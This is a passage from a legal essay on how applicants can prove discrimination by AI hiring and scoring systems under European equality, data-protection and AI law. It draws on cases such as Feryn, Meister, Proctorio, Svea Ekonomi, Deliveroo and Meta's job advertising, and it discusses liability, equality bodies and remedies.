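An equality body faces less of that difficulty. The director of Feryn, a Belgian firm that sold and installed garage doors, said publicly that it could not employ "immigrants" because customers were reluctant to let them into their homes. The Belgian equality body sued, and a Brussels labour court dismissed the claim because there was no sign that Feryn had turned down a particular applicant because of ethnic origin. In *Feryn* (2008), the Court of Justice held that the statement was direct discrimination even without an identifiable victim, because it would deter people from applying. The statement was also enough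 to raise a presumption that the firm's recruitment policy was discriminatory, which the firm could rebut by showing that it recruited differently in practice. The directive allows countries to let equality bodies sue without an identifiable victim, as Belgium did.

Employers rarely announce that their software ranks women lower. But many systems now run on language models, so recruiters can state in plain words what the system should look for. Unlike the public statement in *Feryn*, an instruction to prefer "young men without family commitments" would not deter anyone from applying if nobody outside the company saw it, but it would be at least as strong as evidence of how the company recruits.

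Galina Meister, a systems engineer with a Russian degree that Germany recognised, applied twice to the German company Speech Design for a software developer job. It rejected her both times without an interview or an explanation. The Court of Justice's press release *Galina Meister v Speech Design Carrier Systems GmbH* (2012) explains that a rejected applicant who plausibly meets the requirements still has no right to know whether the employer hired someone else. But an employer's refusal to give her any access to information "may be one of the factors" that raise a presumption of discrimination. *Selection for interview*, by the law firm Thompsons, notes that the German court also had to take into account the company's admission about Meister's level of expertise.

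Meister still lost when Germany's Federal Labour Court decided in 2013 that the company's silence did not suggest discrimination in her case. A refusal to answer can therefore strengthen other evidence but is unlikely to be enough alone. The woman should nevertheless write to the employer soon after her rejection, asking whether software ranked her and what share of men and what share of women it passed. If the employer ignores precise questions that it could easily answer, its silence will look worse in court.

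### The CV-ranking case in numbers

Suppose a court-appointed expert examines a year of the employer's vacancies and finds that the system passed 300 of 1,000 men and 180 of 1,000 women to the recruiters. The women's pass rate (18%) is 0.60 times the men's (30%).

Chance alone can produce some difference, so the expert calculates a z-score, which compares the gap with the differences that chance typically produces. Overall, 480 of the 2,000 applicants passed, or 24%. If men and women had the same chance of passing, the typical chance difference between two groups of this size would be

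√(0.24 × 0.76 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)) ≈ 0.019, or 1.9 percentage points.

The actual gap of 12 points is about 6.3 times the standard error, which is the z-score. The same calculation gives very different results for smaller groups.

| Applicants | Men who passed | Women who passed | Ratio of pass rates | z-score | How often chance alone would produce a gap at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
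| 1,000 men and 1,000 women | 300 | 180 | 0.60 | 6.3 | Less than once in a billion |
| 100 men and 100 women | 30 | 18 | 0.60 | 2.0 | About 5 times in 100 |
| 200 men and 200 women, one vacancy | 13 | 7 | 0.54 | 1.4 | About 17 times in 100 |

The last row is closest to the woman's vacancy, where 400 people applied and recruiters read the first 20 CVs. Even a shortlist of 13 men and 7 women would prove little, so she needs data from many vacancies. She could also ask the expert to compare everyone's scores instead of counting who passed, because this would use information about all 400 applicants.

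With 1,000 applicants of each sex, the figures almost rule out chance, provided they describe 2,000 different people and not a smaller number who applied repeatedly. They do not show why the gap exists. Suppose the jobs require a technical licence, which 750 of the men and 450 of the women hold, and the system passes 40% of licence holders of either sex and nobody else. Then 300 men and 180 women would pass, and the gap would come from the licence requirement. Because that requirement puts women at a disadvantage, the employer would have to justify it, and proof that the work needs a licence would be a good justification.

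The figures also do not show that the woman herself would have passed a fair test. If women had passed at the men's rate, 300 would have got through instead of 180. The extra 120 are about 15% of the 820 women the system rejected. Under the reasoning in *D.H.*, all 820 belong to the disadvantaged group, and she would not have to prove that she was one of the 120. Whether she lost an actual job is a separate question that affects how much compensation she can expect.

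European courts have set no fixed threshold for such figures. In *Specialarbejderforbundet i Danmark v Dansk Industri*, a 1995 case about piecework pay, the Court of Justice required "significant statistics" that disclose an "appreciable difference". In *Enderby*, a 1993 case about a lower-paid job done almost exclusively by women, it left national judges to decide whether the figures covered enough people and whether they might reflect chance or a short-term situation. In 1978, American agencies adopted a rule of thumb that a pass rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counted as evidence of adverse impact. The woman's ratio of 0.60 is well below that threshold.

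A fixed threshold would make the law more predictable, but the result would depend on how the parties counted. Women's pass rate is 0.60 times men's, but the employer could instead cite rejection rates of 82% for women and 70% for men, which make the gap look smaller. Statisticians often treat a gap as significant if chance would produce it less than 5 times in 100. With 100 applicants of each sex, this gap just meets that test, but it fails under a slightly more cautious calculation, which gives about 7 in 100. Even a fair employer would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if it ran the test separately on 20 vacancies. Judges are right to consider the size of the gap, the number of people and the other evidence together.

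### Rights to an explanation

The woman may be able to find out more about her own score. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in the solely automated decisions covered by Article 22. The Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025.

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check suggested that she could not afford it. She asked Dun & Bradstreet, which had carried out the check, how it had assessed her. The Court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. Dun & Bradstreet might comply by telling her how far different personal data would have changed the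 result.

Dun & Bradstreet also relied on trade secrets. The Court held that a company that considers information secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. National law may not lay down a general rule excluding trade secrets from the right of access.

The woman can use this right because nobody opened her CV before the system rejected her. If a recruiter had been involved, the employer might deny that the decision was automated, and she would have to argue, as in *SCHUFA*, that the ranking itself was the decision.

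Article 86 of the AI Act gives a right to an explanation even where a person made the final decision. It covers most high-risk systems on the Act's list, including those for recruitment and credit. If a decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. An employer could argue that it has no practical effect until December 2027, when the postponed rules on high-risk systems start to apply.

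An explanation under either law concerns one person. Suppose the employer tells the woman that a two-year gap in her CV lowered her score by 12 points, and that she would otherwise have had an interview. The explanation may be accurate, and a man with the same gap would get the same one. To show indirect discrimination, she needs to know how many of the men and how many of the women who applied had such gaps, and the employer does not have to include that in the explanation.

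The explanation is more useful for a claim of direct discrimination. If the employer tells an applicant that her score would have been higher without the words "maternity leave", she hardly needs statistics. Explanations also become more useful when people pool them. If fifty rejected women and fifty rejected men compared theirs, they might see a pattern, though volunteers may not be typical of all rejected applicants, and someone has to bring them together.

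The claimant needs a court order to obtain the other applicants' data, and the GDPR does not rule one out. In *Norra Stockholm Bygg* (2023), a case about a Swedish building company's staff records, the Court of Justice held that a national court may order a party to produce other people's personal data as evidence, but must weigh those people's interests and limit the disclosure to what is necessary. The pass rates for men and women contain no names and reveal almost nothing about how a model works.

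### The exam software in Amsterdam

A Dutch case shows both stages applied to software. During the pandemic, students at the university VU Amsterdam took exams at home, supervised by a program called Proctorio that used the webcam to check that a face was visible. Robin Pocornie, a Black student, reported that the program often failed to detect her face and that she had to shine a lamp on it. She complained to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the national equality body, whose decisions are not binding.

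In December 2022 the Institute found that she had raised a presumption of indirect discrimination. She had described her own difficulties and pointed to research showing that face detection often works less well on darker skin. She did not have to prove how Proctorio's software worked or produce figures for the university's other students. The Institute gave the university a chance to prove that the software had not disadvantaged her.

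The university succeeded by producing log data from the exams. In October 2023 the Institute concluded that the data did not show that Pocornie had had more trouble than other students because of her skin colour. But the Institute criticised how the university had handled her complaint, and pointed out that such software could still discriminate in other cases.

The first decision is encouraging for claimants because general research combined with one person's experience was enough. The woman could try the same approach with published tests of hiring software, but their results conflict. Gao and colleagues found that most recent models slightly favoured women, so an employer would respond to the studies she cited by citing others. Research on the particular product would help her much more.

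The second decision shows how much the proof depends on records that the company and its supplier control. Logs can show that the program detected the student's face, but not necessarily that she had to put a lamp next to her screen to be detected. A court that relies on such data should let the claimant's own expert check what the program recorded and what it left out.

### When the same CV gets different scores

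Tests become harder to interpret if a system is inconsistent. The campaign group Privacy International tried two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, in early 2026 and published the results in July as *Humanless Resources*. Two staff members each submitted their real CV to ten identical advertisements, one applying as a legal officer and the other as a technologist. Talenteria's scores for the same CV ranged from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10 for the legal officer and from 1.9 to 3.3 for the technologist.

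Privacy International's *Technical Annex* (2026) describes tests of two hiring platforms. When researchers told one of them, Talenteria, to reject everyone who scored below 6, identical legal CVs fell on both sides of the cutoff. Talenteria also applied the rule inconsistently, rejecting two technologist applications that scored 2.83 but not others with the same score. The researchers then had ChatGPT write CVs from the job advertisements. Both platforms scored these higher than the CVs staff had written, even though one of the ChatGPT CVs had an unfilled placeholder where the degree should have been. The platforms wrote short summaries of each candidate but did not explain how they had calculated the scores.

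Talenteria (2026) replied that it had since moved to newer AI models, based its scoring more closely on each job's requirements and let recruiters override the scores. It added that qualified human reviewers may also judge the same CV differently. Manatal did not respond.

The tests were small and used free trial versions. They also measured consistency rather than bias. A system can be inconsistent for everyone without discriminating, so the tests do not show that either platform treats women or ethnic minorities worse.

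When a system scores the same CV differently from one run to the next, a single comparison shows very little, whether a claimant or an employer presents it. Suppose the scores for one CV typically vary by half a point, and the system also marks women down by 0.3 points. If an expert scored a woman's CV once with her name and once with a man's, the man's version would get the lower score about one time in three. Averaging 100 runs of each version would make the bias clear.

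An unreliable system is also harder to justify. If it puts women at a disadvantage, the employer has to show that it is an appropriate way of finding good staff, which will be difficult if the same CV can pass one time and fail the next.

Talenteria releases a new version about once a month, so the version that ranked the woman may no longer exist by the time a court hears her case. She should ask the employer at once to keep that version, its settings and the scores. If she has raised a presumption of discrimination and the employer can no longer show how the old version worked, the lack of evidence counts against the employer.

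### Should the burden shift further?

Because the first stage is hard to pass, some lawyers want to make it easier or remove it. In a 2023 legal opinion for Germany's federal anti-discrimination commissioner, Indra Spiecker genannt Döhmann and Emanuel Towfigh recommended new disclosure duties and a lighter burden of proof for people who complain about algorithms. Under the most radical version, once a rejected applicant shows that software was used in the decision, the company would have to prove that its system does not discriminate.

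The argument for completely reversing the burden of proof is that the company chose the system, profits from it and can test it, while the applicant can't. The Strasbourg Court has accepted similar reasoning where the authorities alone know what happened. But a complete reversal would let any of the 820 rejected women or 700 rejected men make the employer disprove discrimination without first showing any fact that suggests it. Many employers would settle weak claims to avoid the cost of an expert.

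Presuming that an opaque system discriminates would also treat software more strictly than people. A manager who throws away CVs is at least as opaque as a model, and the employer in Kelly-Lyth's example that kept relying on biased managers would be legally safer than the one that replaced them with a less biased tool. The best reply is that a company can test software in ways it can't test a manager, such as by running the same CV 10,000 times with different names. It is reasonable to ask more of a company when it can do more, but this is a stronger argument for a duty to test the system than for a presumption that it discriminates.

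A narrower rule would shift the burden of proof to the company only if it had failed to do something it should have done. The Council of Europe's 2026 recommendation on equality and AI suggests that governments consider such a rule for companies that take no measures against bias or break a duty to disclose. EU law already has one for pay. Under the Pay Transparency Directive, which member states had to implement by June 2026, an employer that has not met its transparency duties must prove that it did not discriminate, even if the employee has no other evidence. This does not apply if the breach was clearly unintentional and minor.

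Applied to hiring, such a rule might require employers to compare the pass rates of men and women every year and give the results to any rejected applicant who asks. Employers that did so would keep the ordinary two stages of proof. This seems the best of the proposals because companies could avoid the heavier burden by doing something cheap and useful, and applicants would get the figures they now lack. It would work less well for ethnic origin, which employers are mostly not allowed to record, and for small firms with too few applicants to produce meaningful figures.

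Trade secrets are a weak objection to a rule limited to pass rates. The burden on small firms is a more serious objection, because a small firm that buys a ranking system may have no access to the model and no staff who could test it. The firm could ask the provider for test results before signing the contract, but a provider with many larger customers might refuse.

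## Who answers when a company's system discriminates

If the woman proves her case, the employer will normally be held responsible for the ranking, even though another firm built the system. Courts and equality bodies in Europe have dealt with only a few similar cases. In most of them, the company that used the system had to defend it, regardless of who built it.

### A credit score from an outside firm

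The Finnish case about an online credit score began in July 2015, when the finance company Svea Ekonomi refused to let a man in his thirties buy building materials on credit. When he asked why, the company first said it did not have to give a reason. It then said it had relied on a score from an outside service, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*.

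The man had no record of missed payments, and Svea Ekonomi had not looked at his income. His score depended on his age, sex, first language and place of residence. Men received fewer points than women because men more often fail to pay their debts, and Finnish speakers received fewer than Swedish speakers for the same reason. He would have got the loan if he had been a woman or a native Swedish speaker.

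Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman investigated for more than a year and took the case to the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal, with the scoring criteria as the main evidence. In March 2018 the tribunal found direct discrimination on several grounds at once under Finnish equality legislation. It prohibited the practice and set a conditional fine of €100,000, payable only if the company disobeyed, according to *Algorithms in credit scoring*, a summary by Equinet, the network of European equality bodies. Svea Ekonomi said it would appeal but never did, so the decision is final and binding.

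The company defended its method for economic reasons. The tribunal did not accept that group statistics could replace an assessment of the applicant's own finances, even though men default more often. It did not need Article 14, because Finnish law has its own open list of grounds of discrimination, which names language and also covers other personal characteristics, such as where someone lives.

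The order bound the lender, not the scoring service. FIN-FSA, Finland's financial supervisor, has told banks that they are responsible for lending lawfully even if an external agency rates their customers. The Data Protection Ombudsman also ordered Svea Ekonomi to change how it processed applicants' data and to explain the logic of its automated decisions to the complainant, according to the EDPB's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices*.

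### Riders who missed their shifts

The food delivery company Deliveroo built its own system, so the Bologna case raised no question about a supplier's responsibility. Every Monday, its Italian riders booked their working hours for the following week. The 15% with the best statistics could book from 11 a.m., the next 25% from 3 p.m. and everyone else from 5 p.m. One rider testified that he could book up to 40 hours in the first group, 13 to 17 in the second and one or two in the third.

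Tribunale di Bologna's *Ordinanza* (2021) describes two parts to the statistics. The first, reliability, fell when a rider failed to log in within 15 minutes of the start of a booked session. The second rose when a rider worked on Friday, Saturday and Sunday evenings. The app accepted logins only from inside the delivery zone, so a rider on strike had to travel there to protect their ranking, and a rider at home with a sick child could not protect it.

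Three trade unions sued Deliveroo under the Italian decree that implements Directive 2000/78. They did not have to name a victim, because Italian law lets unions act where discrimination affects a group whose members nobody can readily identify. They relied on testimony and Deliveroo's web pages, and never saw the code. Deliveroo never explained exactly how it calculated the statistics, and the judge held this against it.

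Deliveroo said its system neither detected nor considered why riders missed a session. But its only witness admitted that staff corrected the statistics when an accident kept a rider off consecutive shifts or when the app crashed. The judge concluded that the company could take the reasons for an absence into account when it chose to. The company discriminated indirectly by treating striking or sick riders like those who simply did not turn up. The reasoning resembles *Thlimmenos*, in which the European Court of Human Rights held that Greece should have distinguished a religious objector from other offenders.

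Deliveroo had dropped the booking system in November 2020, so there was no longer a practice to stop, but the judge refused its request to end the case. Her binding order of 31 December 2020 required the company to publish the decision on its website and an extract in the newspaper *La Repubblica*, and to pay the unions €50,000. The riders received nothing under the order. IREL's *Italy, Order of the Court of Bologna* (2020), a summary on a labour relations website, calls the discriminatory algorithm "Frank", but Deliveroo told the court that Frank was a separate program that assigned deliveries.

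Of these cases, this one shows the Convention's influence most clearly. The Convention imposed no duty on Deliveroo, but it affected how the judge interpreted the law that did. The judge cited three Strasbourg judgments, including *D.H.*, on the meaning of indirect discrimination. Directive 2000/78 covers belief but doesn't mention trade unions, and the judge followed a ruling by Italy's Court of Cassation that "personal beliefs" include union membership. The Court of Cassation had reasoned that the Convention could help define the freedom of belief that the directive protects.

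### Job advertisements on Facebook

The campaign group Global Witness placed real job advertisements on Facebook in several countries and asked only that the platform show them to adults who were likely to click on them. Facebook showed advertisements for mechanics mostly to men and those for preschool teachers mostly to women. Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights organisation, complained to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights.

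In February 2025 the Institute found that Facebook's owner, Meta, had discriminated by sex, contrary to Dutch equal treatment law. In October 2025, after a complaint by Global Witness and two French women's groups, the Défenseur des droits, the French ombudsman and equality body, found that the same practice was indirect sex discrimination under French law. It recommended changes and asked Meta to report back within three months. Meta disagreed with the decision. Neither decision is binding, so someone would have to go to court to force Meta to change the system.

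These complaints were unusually easy to prove. Facebook gives advertisers a breakdown of who saw each advertisement, so anyone who buys a few advertisements can measure the gap. A job applicant cannot test an employer's ranking system this way.

Meta was not the employer for any of these jobs. It already limited how employers could target job advertisements by sex, but the sorting happened afterwards, in Meta's own delivery system. An employer could ask Facebook to show a vacancy to everybody and still reach almost only men. It makes sense for the platform to answer in such a case, because it chooses the audience and has the figures.

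Neither finding depended on Article 14, which probably does not cover the practice at all.

### A courier and a face check

Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier who worked for Uber Eats in England from 2019, challenged the company over its face checks. The app regularly prompted him for a selfie and compared it with his stored photograph using Microsoft's facial recognition technology. In 2021 Uber Eats removed him from the platform, citing repeated mismatches.

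He sued Uber in an employment tribunal under the Equality Act 2010, alleging race discrimination. He relied on his own record of failed checks and on research into the higher error rates of facial recognition for people with darker skin. Uber said that people reviewed the software's results. It tried to have the claim thrown out early and failed. In March 2024, months before the full hearing, it paid him an undisclosed sum to settle. The tribunal therefore never ruled on the software, and Microsoft was not a party to the claim.

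Article 14 had no recorded effect on the outcome. It might have mattered if the case had gone to judgment, because British tribunals must interpret the Equality Act compatibly with Convention rights as far as possible. Biometric checks also fall within private life under Article 8 much more clearly than reading a CV that an applicant has submitted.

### An accusation against a software firm

In October 2026, former employees of a start-up in Alsace, eastern France, accused it of using AI to develop recruitment software that screened out women, older people and people of African origin. The company denies this, according to Boursorama's *Ni femmes, ni profils "exotiques"* (2026).

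This dispute differs from the other cases because it concerns the firm that made the software, and because the alleged discrimination was deliberate. If such an accusation were true of any provider, the evidence could be much simpler than statistics: written instructions, the software's settings or a former employee's testimony might show what its makers intended. In France, refusing to hire people because of their sex, age or origin is a crime, so a company that knowingly supplied software for this purpose could also be prosecuted as an accomplice.

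### Why the employer usually answers

Equality law regulates relationships, such as those between an employer and an applicant or a lender and a borrower. The woman applied to the employer, which rejected her. The employer also chose the software, set the job requirements and decided to read only the top CVs. As in Dekker's case, the employer's good intentions are no defence.

If employers could avoid liability by buying a biased system instead of building one, they would all have a reason to buy. The applicant would then have to find an unknown firm, perhaps on another continent, and prove what it had done. An employer may find liability unfair if the provider refused to let it test the product, but unlike the applicant, it knows who the provider is and can refuse to buy from a firm that will not share its test results.

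Consistent with this, the Finnish lender had to answer for a score it had bought, the Dutch university for Proctorio's exam software, and Uber for Microsoft's face recognition.

### When the woman could reach the provider

She has several possible routes to the software firm, though none is as simple as a claim against the employer.

A provider that makes the selection itself, as Meta does when it chooses an advertisement's audience, may fall directly under national equality law. In a 2020 case about an Italian lawyer who said on the radio that he would never hire gay people, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that the ban on discrimination in recruitment can cover statements by anyone who has, or appears to have, a decisive influence on an employer's recruitment. A provider whose ranking determines who gets an interview has such an influence in practice. But that case concerned public statements,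 and the Court might not extend its reasoning to a supplier that never dealt with applicants.

Some countries also hold accomplices liable. The British Equality Act prohibits knowingly helping another person to discriminate. This could cover a provider that adds an age filter at a customer's request, but not one that does not know its model is biased. Under the EU directives, instructing someone to discriminate counts as discrimination, so the customer that asked for the filter would also be liable.

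Article 82 of the GDPR gives people a right to compensation from a company whose breach of the regulation harms them. The right covers distress as well as financial loss, and a claimant would not have to prove that the system was biased. Most recruitment software firms process CVs on the employer's behalf. They are liable only if they breach the duties the GDPR places specifically on firms in that role, or ignore the employer's lawful instructions. A firm that decides for itself how to use the data, for example to train its next model, has the full duties of a data controller. If both companies are responsible for the same harm, the claimant can claim the whole amount from either, and the one that pays can recover a share from the other.

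*SCHUFA* helps the claimant because the Court of Justice treated the credit agency's score as a decision in itself. By analogy, a provider that calculates and sells scores on its own account could be held responsible for them. In the Finnish case, however, the tribunal treated only the lender as having discriminated. Different companies can therefore be responsible for the same score under data protection law and discrimination law.

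**General liability law.** The woman could also claim that the firm built or tested the system carelessly. She would usually have to prove that the firm was careless and that this caused her loss. In some countries, including Germany, the general rules on negligence do not cover purely financial losses.

Sometimes the employer is legally the provider. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a company takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially changes the system or uses ordinary software for a high-risk purpose. An employer may therefore become a provider if a recruiter tells a general-purpose chatbot to rank CVs. It would then have to test the system for bias and document it, which few small firms could do.

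### What a contract can shift

The contract between the employer and the provider can settle which of them ultimately pays. The provider might guarantee that the product has passed specified bias tests, and agree to supply test results for each new version and repay any compensation the employer has to pay. The employer should also ask for access to logs and help in court, since it may have to prove that the ranking was fair.

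But the woman did not sign this contract, so it cannot take away her claim. Even though the provider accepted "all responsibility for bias", the employer cannot tell her to pursue the provider instead.

The contract may also limit how much the provider must repay. Suppose 40 women win €5,000 each from the employer, and the contract limits the provider's liability to one year's licence fee of €20,000. The employer bears €180,000 of the €200,000 total, or all of it if the provider has gone bankrupt. A multinational may be able to negotiate a higher limit, but a small employer will probably have to accept the provider's standard terms.

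### The liability directive that the Commission withdrew

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to make claims like the woman's against the provider easier. It gave discrimination in AI-assisted recruitment as an example of the harm it meant to address.

The proposal would still have required claimants to show that the provider or deployer was at fault, so it would not have created strict liability, but it would have helped them with the evidence. A court could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system and, if the company refused, presumed that the company had breached its duty of care. Once fault was established, the court could also have presumed, under certain conditions, that the fault had led to the system's output. The claimant would still have had to show that the output caused her loss.

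In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", and it did so that October. Some businesses had argued that the AI Act and the new rules on defective products made the directive unnecessary. Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament in charge of the proposal, opposed the withdrawal.

Losing the directive matters little for the woman's claim against her employer, because equality law requires no fault and already shifts the burden of proof, so it helps her more than the directive would have. The loss matters more for a claim against the provider, because negligence law differs across the 27 member states and, in many of them, she has weak rights to the other side's documents.

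### Why product liability law does not fill the gap

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive imposes liability without fault and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date.

However, the directive provides compensation only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of data not used for work. Its preamble states that discrimination, purely financial loss and breaches of privacy do not by themselves trigger liability. The woman therefore has no claim under the directive for losing an interview.

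She might try to use the directive if the rejection led to depression that a doctor diagnosed. She would have to show that the software was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused her illness. A court would probably find this far-fetched for a CV-ranking tool. The argument is more plausible for a health app that fails to recognise a disease on darker skin and so delays treatment. The patient could then claim for the physical harm, but not for the discrimination itself.

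The directive contains rules on disclosure and presumptions similar to those that the Commission proposed for AI liability. A patient injured by faulty software can therefore get help with evidence that is unavailable to a rejected applicant suing a provider. This difference is hard to justify by the difficulty of proof, since both claimants need to find out how a model works. One defence is that strict liability for lost opportunities would be very expensive for software firms, because one biased product can affect millions of people. But the Commission's withdrawn proposal required fault, so this defence does not explain why applicants could not at least have had the proposal's help with evidence.

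### What equality bodies can do

The people in the decided and settled cases all won with outside help. The Finnish ombudsman took up the borrower's complaint, unions sued Deliveroo, campaign groups gathered the evidence about Facebook, and the British equality commission and a couriers' union paid for Manjang's case. An equality body can spend a year investigating a system that affected one person only slightly, but few people would pay for that themselves.

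Two EU directives from 2024 set minimum standards for equality bodies. Directive 2024/1500 covers sex discrimination at work, which includes the woman's case. Directive 2024/1499 covers the other grounds and areas in the older equality directives, such as ethnic origin and the sale of goods and services. Both require governments to give them independence and enough staff and money. According to the preambles, these resources should include access to people who can assess automated systems.

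Under the directives, an equality body must be able to:

- advise and assist victims;
- inquire into suspected discrimination, with effective rights to obtain the necessary information and documents;
- give its opinion on a case or decide it;
- take part in court proceedings.

The power to inquire is the most important of these for the woman, because the equality body could ask the employer for the pass rates of men and women over several years. She should approach the body before she sues, since member states may require inquiries to stop once a court is dealing with the same case. Member states may also give this power to another authority.

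States also have considerable choice over the body's other powers. They can limit it to non-binding opinions, like those in the two Meta cases, or let it issue binding decisions, as the Finnish tribunal does. Every body must be able to submit observations to a court, but the state needs to grant it only one of three further powers: suing on behalf of victims, joining a case in their support or suing in its own name. Suing in its own name, as the Belgian equality body did in *Feryn*, would be the most useful power against discriminatory software.

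Member states had to implement both directives by 19 June 2026, so the Commission can now take action against any that are late. An equality body gains powers over private companies under a directive only once national law grants them. If the woman's country has not finished legislating, its equality body will therefore usually have to work with its old powers.

Xenidis points out that equality bodies do not know where to start asking if public administrations do not disclose which systems they use. She mentions a French request for information about a risk-scoring system for family benefits. The authority released a partly blacked-out list of variables, and source code only for older models. Private employers are not subject to such requests, so equality bodies depend even more on complaints, leaks and outside tests.

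### Documents and tests under Article 77

Article 77 of the AI Act also lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights, which can include equality bodies, obtain any documentation the Act requires companies to create or keep, if they need it for their work. For the ranking system, this would include the provider's description of its training data and the results of its bias tests. If the documents do not show whether discrimination has occurred, the body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test of the system.

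The 2026 amendments to the Act began with a Commission proposal to change how these requests are made. Under the original Article 77, the equality body asked the company directly. The Commission proposed that it instead make a reasoned request to the market surveillance authority, which would pass on the documents and obtain them from the provider or deployer where necessary. This gives companies a single point of contact and spares the equality body from arguing with reluctant providers. But it also makes the equality body dependent on another authority, which may be short of staff or give a discrimination case low priority. A deadline for answering would solve much of this problem.

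A request for documentation under the AI Act will produce little, whoever receives it, until the postponed duties on high-risk systems start to apply in December 2027. Until then, the power to inquire under the equality bodies directives is more useful, and it is not limited to what the AI Act requires companies to document.

### Money, fines and orders

| Remedy | Who can grant it | What it means for the woman |
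|---|---|---|
| Compensation under equality law | A court | Money from the employer |
| Compensation under the GDPR | A court | Money from a company whose breach harmed her, even without proof of bias |
| Fine under the GDPR | Usually the data protection authority | No money; up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, if higher |
| Fine for breaching the AI Act's high-risk duties | The competent national authority or a court | No money; up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, with the lower figure for small firms |
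| Order to stop or change the practice | A court or, in some countries, an equality tribunal | No money, but perhaps a fair ranking next time |

EU law requires sanctions for discrimination to be effective, proportionate and dissuasive. In 1984 the Court of Justice ruled on the case of Sabine von Colson, whom a German prison had refused to hire because she was a woman. The German court thought it could award her only her travel costs of 7.20 marks. The Court of Justice held that a country that relies on compensation has to make it adequate and more than nominal. It did not require the prison to hire her, and the woman in the CV case probably could not insist on the job either.

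Directive 2006/54 now forbids a fixed upper limit on compensation for sex discrimination, except where the employer proves that the only harm was its refusal to consider the application. German law, for example, limits compensation for non-financial harm to three months' pay if the applicant would not have got the job anyway, which is €10,500 for an office job at €3,500 a month. To use this limit against her, the employer would have to prove that she would have failed in a fair selection, which would be difficult if nobody read her CV.

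Such sums matter to an individual applicant but may not worry a large employer. Xenidis argues that making automated systems lawful is expensive, because it takes good data, testing and trained staff, and that promises of large savings leave out these costs. A company that expects one successful claim every few years may find it cheaper to pay that claim than to test its system.

Collective claims can greatly increase what a company owes. If all 820 women whom the system rejected in the earlier example received €2,000 each, the employer would owe €1.64 million. The EU equality directives require states to let associations with a legitimate interest support victims or act for them with their consent. They do not require states to allow claims on behalf of unnamed groups, but Italy does allow them, as the Bologna case shows. Since 2025, French law has allowed group actions in nearly every field,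 including discrimination.

The EU's Representative Actions Directive lets approved organisations sue for many consumers at once, but only over breaches of listed EU laws. The list includes the GDPR and the AI Act but not the equality directives. Borrowers whom a bank's model had profiled unlawfully could benefit, but a job applicant probably could not, because the directive protects consumers. She would have a better prospect with a union or an equality body acting under national law.

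The woman might also get a useful result without a judgment. In an interview with EKF (2024), Switzerland's federal commission for women's issues, the lawyer David Raedler describes a client whom an employer had rejected with the help of recruitment software. She had to prove the discrimination herself, without precise information about how the software worked. At the conciliation hearing, Raedler said he would ask for an expert examination, and the judges encouraged the parties to pause the case. The employer then agreed to test how the software would rate five CVs. Raedler based them on his client's and added international experience or degrees from prestigious universities to the women's. Such a test costs far less than a trial, but five CVs can reveal only a strong and consistent bias.

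A court order requiring one company to stop using the system would protect its later applicants, but the provider's other customers could go on using the same model until someone sued them too. A data protection authority can ban unlawful processing by any company within its jurisdiction, but only if the processing breaches the GDPR. From December 2027, market surveillance authorities will be able to require the provider itself to correct a high-risk system or withdraw it from the market, which would change the ranking for every customer's applicants at once.
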